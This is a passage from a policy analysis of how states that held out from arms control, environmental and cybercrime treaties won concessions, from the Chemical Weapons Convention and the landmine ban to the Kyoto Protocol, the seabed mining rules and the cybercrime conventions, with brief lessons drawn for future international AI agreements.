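The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so no state could openly exempt itself when it joined. The US Congress instead created exemptions through domestic law. Under an act of October 1998, the president can refuse any inspection that, in the words of the U.S. Code, "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Another section of the Code bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the country. Tucker describes a third exemption, which sharply limits how many American chemical plants must be declared and routinely inspected.

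While Congress was still drafting the act, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* argued that the power to refuse inspections directly contradicted what the United States had accepted on joining. Domestic law does not change a state's duties to other members, but in practice those members would have had to enforce those duties. They had little occasion to do so, since no state requested a challenge inspection of another in the convention's first four years.

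The deadline put pressure on the United States from abroad, and it probably also gave leverage to the senators who wanted these exemptions. Tucker says the Clinton administration accepted the legislation as part of the deal that secured ratification. The administration had to ratify by a fixed date, so it was in a weak position to refuse.

Congress was so slow to pass the act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention that the United States did not declare its chemical plants until May 2000, three years late. Inspectors could not make routine visits to American companies in the meantime, so European companies received most of the inspections. In 1999 the European states refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Because they had complied promptly, their companies had spent two years under inspections that their American competitors avoided.

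According to Tucker, India and Russia had begun to copy the American exemptions by 2001. The United States had drafted much of the treaty and joined on time, but there is little sign that it got special treatment for doing either. It took the exemptions after joining, and other members tolerated them, probably because the treaty would have been worth much less to them without the United States. A middle power that tried the same thing could expect more resistance.

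### A rule changed for Libya

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, soon after Muammar Gaddafi announced that the country would give up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. It wanted to turn its chemical weapons plant at Rabta into a factory for cheap medicines against AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. Members may convert a former weapons plant if the others approve, but the treaty required every conversion to be finished by April 2003, six years after it entered into force. That deadline had passed before Libya joined.

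A single negative vote can defeat a formal amendment, so Libya asked instead for a "technical change", which can pass if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The United States, Britain and Italy helped Libya find supporters. An American diplomatic cable from July 2004, reproduced by Scoop as *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, lists twelve co-sponsors at the time of submission, eight of them African. Germany and France objected. Germany would have preferred the Rabta plant destroyed, partly because past illegal sales of equipment to Libya made it an embarrassing subject for German politicians.

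Some delegations questioned whether the change was really technical, and the OPCW's legal adviser told the Americans that he was writing a paper to show that it was. According to the cable, many delegations liked the idea without understanding it and might have wavered if anyone had seriously challenged it, and Libya's own mission lacked the expertise to explain the proposal to them.

The opposition faded, and in October the American ambassador, Javits, reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* that the Council had recommended the change unanimously. At the end of November the members approved Libya's plan, subject to the new rule taking effect, and gave the country three years to finish the work. Under the new general limit, recorded in OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), a state must complete any conversion within six years of the convention taking effect for that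 state, so later entrants would get the same period without having to request it.

Libya still had to give up its weapons. The members gave up almost nothing by moving a deadline written for founding members, and the United States and Britain had an obvious interest in showing other governments that disarming would be rewarded. A latecomer with a similar request but no powerful sponsor might have had to demolish its plant. Rabta became a medicines factory. Libya's defence ministry said that an inspection there in November 2024 helped the country regain full standing in the OPCW, according to Libyan Express' *Libya reinstated to Chemical Weapons Watchdog*.

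### What states paid to enter the missile group

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group that admits members by consensus, has no deadline for joining. The United States and six allies set it up in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them. In 1993 the United States adopted a policy that new members, other than recognised nuclear-weapon states, should give up their own offensive missiles of this kind, but it later made exceptions.

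| State | Joined | What it gave up | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | The Condor II ballistic missile | Access to international space projects |
| Brazil | 1995 | Plans for large military missiles | Its satellite-launch rocket, and similar access |
| Ukraine | 1998 | A sale of turbines for an Iranian nuclear reactor | Its Scud missiles, and American help with space work |
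| South Korea | 2001 | Ballistic missiles with ranges over 300 kilometres | A higher limit than the 180 kilometres it had accepted in 1979 |
| India | 2016 | No missiles | Its long-range missiles, and a longer range for one built with Russia |

Argentina had been developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, but it cancelled the project and handed over the parts for destruction. Brazil dropped its military missiles but kept its space rocket, which uses much the same technology. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The HCoC and Latin America* (2022) credits membership with bringing both countries into international space projects. But it also explains that their missile programmes had already struggled because Western states refused to supply key technology, and had lost much of their purpose as relations between Argentina and Brazil improved. Argentina may therefore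 have given up less than the table suggests.

Ukraine had more to bargain with when it sought to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. It had inherited one of the largest Soviet rocket factories and refused to renounce its missiles. The United States also wanted it to cancel a contract to supply turbines for the Bushehr reactor in Iran. In March 1998 Ukraine cancelled the contract, and the United States backed its entry and let it keep its Scuds. South Korea faced North Korean missiles that could already reach all of its territory. In January 2001 an agreement with the United States let it build missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres, and it joined the regime two months later.

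The missile group's terms became easier over time, unlike those of the World Trade Organization. WTO members could keep an applicant waiting with little harm to themselves, whereas members of the missile group wanted to stop the applicant's exports, and each year it stayed outside was another year in which it might sell to Iran or North Korea. But five countries are too few to prove that waiting brought better terms. Ukraine and India would have been difficult to disarm in any year, and Argentina wanted better relations with Washington more than it wanted the Condor missile.

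Membership also gave some protection from American sanctions. A 1990 US law requires the government to punish foreign companies that trade in controlled missile technology, but it exempts sales that a member government has lawfully approved or that go to users in member countries. In 1992 the US government used the law against India's space agency and a Russian company over a sale of rocket engines. Neither India nor Russia was then a member, and the sale would probably have been exempt if Russia had been. Membership did not give states a right to buy, however, and the group's guidelines call for governments to refuse most sales of complete large rockets, even to other members.

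The United States imposed sanctions under this law in 1991 and 1993 over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. China promised to follow the group's guidelines, then applied to join in 2004. The members could not agree to admit it, because the United States and some others doubted that it controlled its companies' exports. As a non-member, China had no part in revising the guidelines it had promised to follow.

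India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016 with American support. Its application had failed the year before, reportedly because Italy objected to India's holding two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. Italy let the application through after the second marine had gone home. India gave up no missiles. Soon after it joined, India and Russia began to extend the range of their BrahMos cruise missile, which they had kept just under 300 kilometres because Russia was a member and India was not. India also gained a vote on new members and could use it against China, which has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

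The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* lists Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan among the governments that shelved or ended missile or space-rocket programmes after the regime was founded. Taiwan has never been a member, so the supply restrictions affected outsiders too. The states that wrote those restrictions in 1987 therefore decided which items would be hard for everyone else to buy.

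### The United States at Oslo

In a reversal of the usual roles, small and middle powers wrote the landmine treaty, and the United States, the world's most powerful state, joined the negotiations late and asked for exemptions.

Earlier talks on landmines had required the agreement of every state present, including those that used mines most, and had produced only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference of 50 states by inviting them back to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes the coalition behind the plan as like-minded small and middle powers that worked with campaigners and deliberately bypassed the UN's disarmament bodies. By the following summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, the Clinton administration faced a campaign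 it could "neither stop nor control".

Leklem reported that the United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would join the final negotiations, which began in Oslo two weeks later. The United States wanted to keep stockpiling and using mines in Korea. It also wanted easier withdrawal for states under threat and a narrower definition of a mine, to protect American anti-tank systems that included anti-personnel mines. Clinton had called for the elimination of landmines in 1994 (Clinton 1997, *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*), so his government could hardly present itself as an opponent of the ban.

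When other delegations rejected the Korean exception, the Americans dropped it and asked to defer some of the treaty's duties for nine years. The Arms Control Association noted that this would have let them keep mines in Korea in the meantime. The Spokesman-Review pointed out that the draft already had a ten-year phase-out, so the change could have postponed full compliance by up to nineteen years.

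On 16 September the Americans asked for another 24 hours to find support. The conference agreed to wait, according to the official record kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The head of the US delegation, Eric Newsom, later announced that he had failed, and the delegates then approved the draft (RFE/RL 1997). Clinton said the same day that the United States would not sign. His reason, quoted by Garamone (1997) in an article for the Pentagon, was that he would not send soldiers abroad without making them "as secure as possible".

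Several things made it easy to refuse the American demands. The conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so the United States had no veto. The treaty would take effect after any forty ratifications, which its supporters could supply alone. Most of the ban's value also came from having no exceptions. An exception for Korea's border would have justified others for India's or Finland's, and delegates who had spent a year resisting such claims from one another would have had to reopen them all for a country that had joined the talks only for the last three weeks. Axworthy said the supporters "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

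It is less clear that the United States would have done better by joining a year earlier. The coalition had formed around a total ban, and an American delegation that demanded a Korean exception in 1996 might have been refused sooner. An early American presence could also have slowed the talks or drawn away the more cautious allies. Some campaigners doubted that Washington was trying. Michael Leveck of the Vietnam Veterans of America told The Spokesman-Review that Washington had never offered anything acceptable to the other countries, and that his group was fairly convinced Washington knew this.

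In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The coalition had shown it could go ahead alone, but unlike the founders in Gruber's account of trade agreements, it could not leave outsiders worse off. The treaty does not ban trade with outsiders or offer technology to members. The United States, Russia and China never joined and kept the legal right to use mines. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and for years the major outsiders largely avoided using theirs, according to Global Rift.

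### An exception that allies won from inside

Eleven years later, a similar coalition negotiated a ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States stayed away from the final talks in Dublin in May 2008, but its allies went. Several of them, including Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, worried that the draft forbade members to assist anyone in a banned act. If an officer from a member state planned an operation with American forces, and the Americans then used cluster munitions, the officer might have broken the treaty or even committed a crime under domestic law.

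The allies won Article 21, which lets members take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use these weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use where it has exclusive control over the choice of weapon. Members must also urge outside states to join and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. Norway and other strong supporters of the ban disliked how broadly some governments later read the article, and Canada's law implementing the treaty caused a long argument over this.

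At Oslo, the United States had asked to keep using a weapon that everyone else was giving up. In Dublin, its allies accepted the ban and asked not to be blamed for someone else's conduct. This was a much smaller request, from governments whose signatures the coalition wanted and expected to get. They had also raised it in earlier rounds, while the text was still open. American forces benefited from the clause without the United States attending the talks or accepting any obligation.

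A middle power whose army or companies depend on American AI models might similarly join a strict agreement if the text protected it when an American partner did something the agreement prohibited. The state would have to negotiate that protection during drafting. If the agreement followed the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, it would allow no reservations, and a state that joined later would have to accept the clause as written.

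### Five neighbours of Russia leave the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the worsening security situation. The three Baltic states were out by the end of the year, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish decision by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, gives most weight to a changed view of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States.

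None of the five joined early. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, while Finland and Poland became parties only in 2012, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. Finland had held back because of its long border with Russia. It joined once it judged the danger tolerable, then later reversed that decision. Waiting let Finland keep its mines for thirteen more years, but it learned nothing in that time that could have helped it predict what Russia would do in 2022.

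The commitment was expensive to reverse because it was so complete. Members must destroy their stocks within four years, and Finland got rid of about a million mines after it joined. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland now plans to buy another million for 100 million euros, with contracts expected by late 2027 and production from 2028. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the mines will come from Finnish factories, which means restarting an industry that the treaty had closed. Finland could leave with six months' notice, but it will have spent about two years outside the treaty before the first new mines are made.

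The price is modest for a national defence budget, and the delay may matter more. The earlier comparison of joining now with waiting used a single figure for the loss from leaving. Finland's case suggests that a government should count both the notice period and the time it needs to rebuild what it gave up. A state could quickly reverse the effects of an AI agreement that only required test reports, but not of one that required it to dismantle computing centres or let a team of specialists disperse, even if both had the same exit clause.

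Ukraine is in a worse position because it joined in 2005, and under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Ukraine has declared the treaty "suspended" until the fighting ends, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Global Rift reports that Russia, which never joined, has used anti-personnel mines extensively. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it has done so since 2014. The American proposal at Oslo to make withdrawal easier would have helped Ukraine, but it would also have let members drop the ban in the circumstances for which campaigners wanted it. At least 84 percent of the people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025 were civilians.

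A treaty with an exception for dangerous borders might have kept the five neighbours of Russia that withdrew. But states might then have destroyed far fewer mines, because many governments can describe a border as dangerous. The existing treaty still has 162 members, including Norway, which also borders Russia and has chosen to stay, so bordering Russia was not enough by itself to make a state leave.

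The withdrawals have also created a problem for states that remain. FOI warns that Finland and Sweden, which plan to fight side by side, will find it hard to operate together because Sweden interprets its duties under the mine ban strictly. The treaty has no equivalent of the clause on joint operations with non-members that American allies later won in Dublin. Few governments in 1997 would have foreseen that Sweden might need such a clause to work with Finland.

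Zaghloul contrasts Finland's reversal with its current push for global controls on AI. Finland broke no rule by leaving, and a government can sincerely support one ban while abandoning another. But its partners now know it will leave an agreement when its security seems to require doing so, and they may ask for a longer notice period next time.

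## Case histories: ozone, climate, seabed mining and cybercrime

The supporters of the landmine ban could refuse American demands because their treaty would take effect without the United States. The ozone, climate and seabed agreements would each have failed or achieved little without certain states that had stayed outside, so their founders offered those states money, emission credits or rewritten rules. The existing members of the cybercrime agreement needed the outsiders less, and the outsiders mainly got a second treaty.

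### A fund for China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay for ten years. China and India still refused to join. Industrial countries had caused nearly all the damage, and the two governments wanted help obtaining the substitutes, which were expensive and mostly controlled by Western companies.

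Both countries used few CFCs at the time, but they had about two billion people between them. If their use had grown to 0.3 kilograms per person, it would have reached about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world use in 1986. The existing members could have given up CFCs entirely and still failed to protect the ozone layer.

In June 1990 the members met in London, agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant about $40 million each for China and India. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records a similar British offer of at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

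The following Monday, according to Hansard (1990), a British opposition politician welcomed the news that China and India had "been brought within the Montreal protocol". Neither had joined yet. China acceded in June 1991, and Hansard (1991) records that the members increased the fund to $200 million that month. India acceded in June 1992.

The reserved $80 million came to about four cents for each Chinese and Indian citizen, so it can hardly explain the two countries' decision by itself. The industrial countries' commitment to keep refilling the fund was worth more, and so was the control that developing countries gained over it. They got seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee, which could not overrule a majority of those seven. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) also lets a developing country notify the other members if it does not receive enough help. They must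 then meet to consider the case before they can start proceedings against it for missing its targets. Russia had no such protection when the US Congress cut funding for destroying Russian chemical weapons.

The 1987 text already offered the ten-year grace period, so China and India did not win it by holding out. A fast-growing country could even lose it by waiting, because a country that used more than 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined did not qualify unless its use later fell below that limit.

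The trade ban limited how long countries could wait to join. From January 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from January 1993 they could not export CFCs to them either. Restrictions on products such as refrigerators were to follow, which mattered to China because it hoped to export them. India's membership took effect about three months before the export ban. China and India made their own CFCs, so the ban threatened them less than countries that imported all their CFCs, which is probably one reason they could hold out when most developing countries could not.

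### What the smaller early members received

Many small developing countries had joined before there was any fund. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988. A UNEP attendance list shows that Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, the Maldives and Uganda took part as members in the working group that prepared proposals for the members. China, India and Brazil attended as non-members, so staying outside had not excluded them from the talks.

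The early members had the same right to the fund as China and India, with no bonus for joining first and no penalty for giving up their leverage. But the fund covered the cost of replacing CFCs, so a country with few refrigerators and no CFC factory received little no matter when it joined. By 1999, when developing countries had to freeze their CFC use, the fund had paid out about $900 million, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. China became its largest recipient.

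The small members therefore benefited from a threat that others had made, much as Finland and Austria benefited from West Germany's delay over nuclear inspections. They also voted in London, which the holdouts could not do. A small state that waited as China did would have gained nothing extra. Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, and they got the same terms as countries that had joined in 1988. By waiting, they had avoided some early obligations, but the grace period had already made those light.

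This precedent may be of limited use to other holdouts. The United States opposed the fund until shortly before the London meeting, and the amendment states that the arrangement does not prejudge what governments may do about other environmental problems. The sums were also modest because CFCs came from a limited number of factories and had substitutes. Paying China and India to give up coal would have cost far more.

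### Russia and the 55 percent

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 55 countries, including industrial countries that together produced 55 percent of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Iceland met the first condition in May 2002 when it became the 55th country to ratify. Being 55th gave Iceland no leverage, because almost any other country could have provided that ratification instead.

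The second condition was much harder to meet. By the middle of 2004 the position was as follows.

| Country or group | Share of industrial countries' 1990 emissions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% | Ratified |
| Japan | 8.5% | Ratified |
| Canada | 3.3% | Ratified |
| Others, mostly in Eastern Europe | 8.2% | Ratified |
| **Total ratified** | **44.2%** | |
| United States | 36.1% | Refused |
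| Russia | 17.4% | Undecided |
| Australia | 2.1% | Refused |

If the United States had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the participating countries would have accounted for 80.3 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, well above the 55 percent required for it to take effect, even without Russia. But President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, which left the countries other than Russia and Australia 10.8 percentage points short. Australia's emissions were too small to fill the gap, so Russia became pivotal without having done anything to bring that about.

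Russia obtained its first concession in 2001, while governments were still settling the detailed rules. Countries could claim credit for carbon absorbed by managed forests, up to a national cap. In July, negotiators in Bonn set Russia's cap at 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia objected, and in November negotiators raised it to 33 million, equal to about 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Japan and Canada also won generous caps. Industrial countries other than the United States made up 63.9 percent of emissions, so Japan and Canada could have blocked the protocol if both had refused to join, but neither could have blocked it alone.

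The forest credits were probably worth less than they looked. Russia had promised only to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when Soviet industry collapsed, so it had far more allowances than it needed even without the credits. It could sell the surplus, but the United States had been the largest likely buyer, so the American withdrawal that made Russia pivotal also made the credits less valuable.

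The other concession concerned trade. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, publicly attacked the protocol for months, warning that it would doom Russia to poverty. The European commissioner Günter Verheugen later suggested to the German parliament that this hostility was part of a strategy to win concessions in Russia's talks on joining the WTO. On 21 May 2004 the European Union and Russia settled their part of those talks. The EU had wanted Russia to charge its own industry much more for gas and to end Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports, but it accepted a gradual price rise and let the monopoly stand. That day Putin promised to speed up ratification. The environmental group Bellona quotes him as explaining that the EU "has met us halfway" on the WTO and that this was bound to help.

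Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February. In return, the EU could offer only its own consent to Russia joining the WTO. Russia still had to satisfy the United States, Georgia and others, and it did not join until August 2012. fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* gives reasons why Russia might have ratified anyway, including the expected income from carbon credits and the chance to rebuild its industry around natural gas, a lower-emission fuel that it had plenty of. The EU may therefore not have needed to offer its consent, though it had no way to be sure.

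Russia's influence did not last. In 2011 Russia, Japan and Canada refused to accept further commitments under the protocol, according to Bellona (2011), but the other parties extended it without them. The next year, those parties restricted the use of surplus allowances over Russia's protests. A pivotal state that joins in return for assets whose value depends on later rules should expect the other parties to restrict those assets once its influence fades.

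Less important countries such as Australia and Iceland won exemptions while others were still writing the rules and wanted everyone's agreement to them. In Kyoto in 1997, Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 8 percent, along with a clause that let it count emissions from clearing land in its 1990 baseline. It then refused to ratify for ten years, which gained it no further concessions. Iceland won the right to a 10 percent increase in Kyoto and a separate exemption for new industrial plants in 2001, before it ratified.

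### Seabed rules rewritten for states that stayed out

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, covers many uses of the sea, including fishing and shipping. Its Part XI dealt with metals on the deep seabed, outside any country's waters, and set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Developing countries had a large majority in the negotiations and wrote much of Part XI in their own favor. The United States voted against the convention, and most other industrial states declined to ratify it.

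Any sixty states could bring the convention into force by ratifying it, so its supporters could go ahead alone, as with the landmine treaty. Developing countries supplied nearly all the ratifications, and the sixtieth came in November 1993, which meant the convention would take effect a year later. But an Authority without industrial members would have had no seabed miners to license, and developing countries would have had to pay for it themselves. The end of the Cold War had also weakened support for state-run industry, and low metal prices had made large profits from the seabed seem a distant prospect.

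The UN Secretary-General began informal talks between members and non-members in 1990. On 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, the General Assembly adopted an agreement that governs how Part XI is applied. Brown (1995) concludes in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI* that the agreement "in effect substantially amends" the mining rules.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
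|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to offer theirs to the Authority's own mining company | No compulsory transfer |
| Output | A ceiling, to protect mines on land | No ceiling, but possible aid for developing countries that lose exports |
| The Authority's mining company | Members had to finance its first mine | It must start with joint ventures, and members need not finance it |
| Changing the system | A review conference could propose changes that bound everyone once three quarters of members ratified | The Authority's council must approve changes first |
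| Votes in the council | Majorities that varied with the subject | Three states in a group of four major consumers or investors can block a decision |

The holdouts also got a reserved seat. Under the text in Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), the group of major consumers on the council must include the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, if that state wants the place. That state was the United States, so the members reserved a seat for a country that had refused to join, whereas founders in the earlier histories reserved seats for themselves.

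States that had ratified early had to accept different terms from those they had ratified. The agreement made this easy, since an existing member that signed it under a simplified procedure was bound a year later unless it objected. Zambia and Zaire, which mined copper and cobalt on land, lost the output ceiling that would have protected them. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Mexico, a member since 1983, told the General Assembly that it had joined the talks because of "a fundamental change in the circumstances" that was preventing any mining under the original rules. Mexico's early ratification had kept it in the talks, which non-members also attended, but had not preserved those rules.

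India did better as an early participant. It had paid to explore the seabed, and in 1987 it became the first country to register a site under interim rules for "pioneer investors". The 1994 agreement preserved the pioneers' claims. As with France's bomb and China's reactor contracts, an asset acquired before the rules were final was safer than a general promise in a treaty.

Germany joined the convention in 1994, Japan and France in 1996 and Britain in 1997, so the rewriting achieved most of its purpose, but it did not bring in the United States. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment*, which argues for American membership, maintains that the agreement dealt with every objection President Reagan had raised and gave the United States a veto over important decisions. But treaties need 67 votes in the US Senate, and the full Senate has never voted on this one. The United States cannot take up its guaranteed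 place on the council until it joins. The members could not withdraw their concessions, because the other industrial states had joined on the new terms.

### The United States moves towards mining alone

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, which Congress had passed as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. The Authority had not yet finished its own rules for commercial mining.

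A second company's deep-sea minerals application cleared an early regulatory step in June 2026 (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). In September, conservation groups sued over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

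The exploration leases that the government awarded the same month raise a different issue, because the United States needs nobody's permission in its own federal waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes a company's $6 million bid for access to 31.5 million acres, all in those waters.

The American legal position in international waters is weaker than the concessions of 1994 might suggest. The convention bars its members from recognising mining rights granted outside it. A company with an American permit could therefore have trouble selling metal to members, hiring their ships or raising money from their banks. The United States could have had secure rights and a veto if it had joined, but it kept its freedom of action instead. Whether that freedom is worth more will depend on whether anyone can mine the seabed at a profit.

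### Who could join the Budapest Convention

In 2001 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, opened the first international treaty on cybercrime for signature in Budapest. Countries that join must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud and help one another collect electronic evidence. Four non-European countries, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, helped draft the treaty.

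Taking part in the drafting let these four states shape the text and gave them a lasting right to join whenever they liked, as Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) explain in *From Budapest to Hanoi*. Any other non-European state needs an invitation, which requires a review of its laws, the unanimous consent of the existing members and a two-thirds vote in the Council's governing committee. The United States ratified about five years after signing, Japan about eleven and Canada about fourteen, all without needing an invitation. South Africa signed but never ratified. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, helped prepare the text but never signed it. Joining the drafting with a right to ratify later is close to ideal for a state that is unsure about a treaty, because it can influence the rules and then wait.

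India had no part in the drafting and has repeatedly given this as a reason for staying out. Kovacs, in *India and the Budapest Convention*, doubts that it is the real reason, because in 2012 India joined a tax treaty it had not negotiated either, which the Council of Europe had developed with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kovacs thinks India's underlying objections were to the content. India wanted more on terrorism and firmer commitments to cooperate, and it disliked a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government. It also worried that signing would weaken its own case for a UN treaty.

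Staying out had a practical disadvantage. India waited an average of three years and four months for replies to requests for evidence under its ordinary legal assistance treaties, according to Kovacs. It had brought its law largely into line with the convention in 2008, so it had done much of the work of membership without gaining access to the members' network for urgent requests.

Brazil made the same complaint about the drafting but eventually joined. EU Cyber Direct notes that Brazil abstained in 2019 when the UN voted on whether to negotiate a rival treaty, though it supported the idea at meetings with Russia, China, India and South Africa. That December the members invited it to join the Budapest Convention. Council of Europe's *Budapest Convention* (2019) mentions one likely benefit, priority for training programmes. Brazil completed its accession in November 2022 as the 68th member.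 Its two decades outside had not changed the text it had criticised. The members had also finished a further protocol on electronic evidence, which opened for signature six months before Brazil joined.

### Russia's rival treaty

Russia had called for a UN treaty on cybercrime since at least 2010, and in 2017 it circulated a draft. Western governments opposed the idea and urged other countries to join the Budapest Convention instead. In December 2019 Russia and its supporters won a General Assembly vote to begin negotiations by 79 to 60, with India voting in favour. A majority of the UN's voting members could force a new negotiation, which no single country outside the Budapest Convention had been able to do.

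That majority split over the treaty's content. Many governments had wanted to help write a treaty, but far fewer wanted Russia's draft. Just Security reports that the negotiators rejected most of Russia's proposals and copied the core of the text from the Budapest Convention. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover offences such as "extremism". In the last session, Iran, with Russia's support, forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards, but only about twenty countries sided with them each time.

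The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 71 states and the EU signed it at the ceremony. India had spent five years negotiating the text but had still not signed by mid-September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026). It signed on 25 September, according to Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026). Any UN member can join without an invitation, and the text leaves out the clause on obtaining data abroad. India therefore gained something by waiting, though most of what it signed resembles the treaty it had refused. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that Russia itself plans to ratify only with reservations.

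The contest also helped the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, which had 64 members when its members invited Brazil to join in 2019 and 82 by August 2026. Just Security attributes the increase partly to the attention the UN talks attracted and partly to the new protocol on evidence. Countries that wanted training or closer cooperation with the West could get them while Western governments were looking for recruits.

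Joining the UN cybercrime convention early may now bring some influence. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories but only three of the forty ratifications the convention needs to take effect. The United States has not signed. In January 2027 governments will discuss a supplementary protocol, in which Russia hopes to include the offences it failed to get into the main text. All UN members can help draft the protocol, but only parties to the convention can vote on adopting it, and the vote requires at least sixty parties. A government that opposes Russia's list therefore has a reason to ratify beyond fighting crime, since it could then vote against the protocol. Governments also have yet to agree on how far outside organisations may take part in the parties' meetings, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary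 Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*.

### What the successful holdouts had in common

Four advantages recur in these cases, though few holdouts had all of them in full.

| Holdout | Size | Approaching threshold or deadline | Allies in bargaining | Alternative to joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and India on ozone | A third of the world's people | A ban on exports to them from 1993 | Each other and other developing countries | Their own CFC factories |
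| Russia on climate | 17.4% of the relevant emissions | The 55 percent rule | Japan and Canada on forests, nobody on trade | No emission limits at all |
| Industrial states on the seabed | Most of the money and technology | The convention taking effect in 1994 | One another | Mining under their own laws |
| India on cybercrime | Large, but members could manage without it | None | A majority in the UN vote | Separate legal assistance treaties, then the UN text |

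A country's size seems to matter most to the terms it is offered, but only insofar as it affects the agreement's purpose. India had about a billion people in both the ozone and the cybercrime cases. Its future use of CFCs could have ruined the ozone agreement, and it received money and new rules. Its absence from the Budapest Convention on cybercrime mainly slowed investigations that involved India, and it was invited to accept the existing text.

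A threshold or deadline makes the other side decide, but it does not always favour the holdout. The Kyoto threshold put pressure on the members, who could not bring the protocol into force without Russia. In the ozone case, the trade ban put more pressure on states outside the agreement. The seabed deadline affected both sides, which may be why they settled in time. The members of the Budapest Convention never faced comparable pressure to improve their offer.

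The industrial states' alternative to the UN seabed mining rules was stronger because they had prepared it together. During the 1980s several of them passed national mining laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. A single country that threatened to mine alone would have risked a dispute with the rest. States too small to have much influence alone can sometimes gain it by acting as a group, as most middle powers would have to in talks on AI. But the group must agree on what it wants as well as what it objects to. The 79 states that voted for a UN cybercrime treaty agreed that there should be one, but not on what it should contain.

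The founders' results depended heavily on how closely they tied concessions to joining. In the ozone case, the extra money was available only if China and India joined, and the fund then paid for particular projects over many years. The EU settled its trade dispute with Russia in return for a public promise, then waited six months for ratification. In the seabed case, the members changed the rules first and hoped the United States would join. More than thirty years later, the United States has the terms it asked for but has not joined and is not bound by them.

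## AI agreements led by Europe and the middle powers

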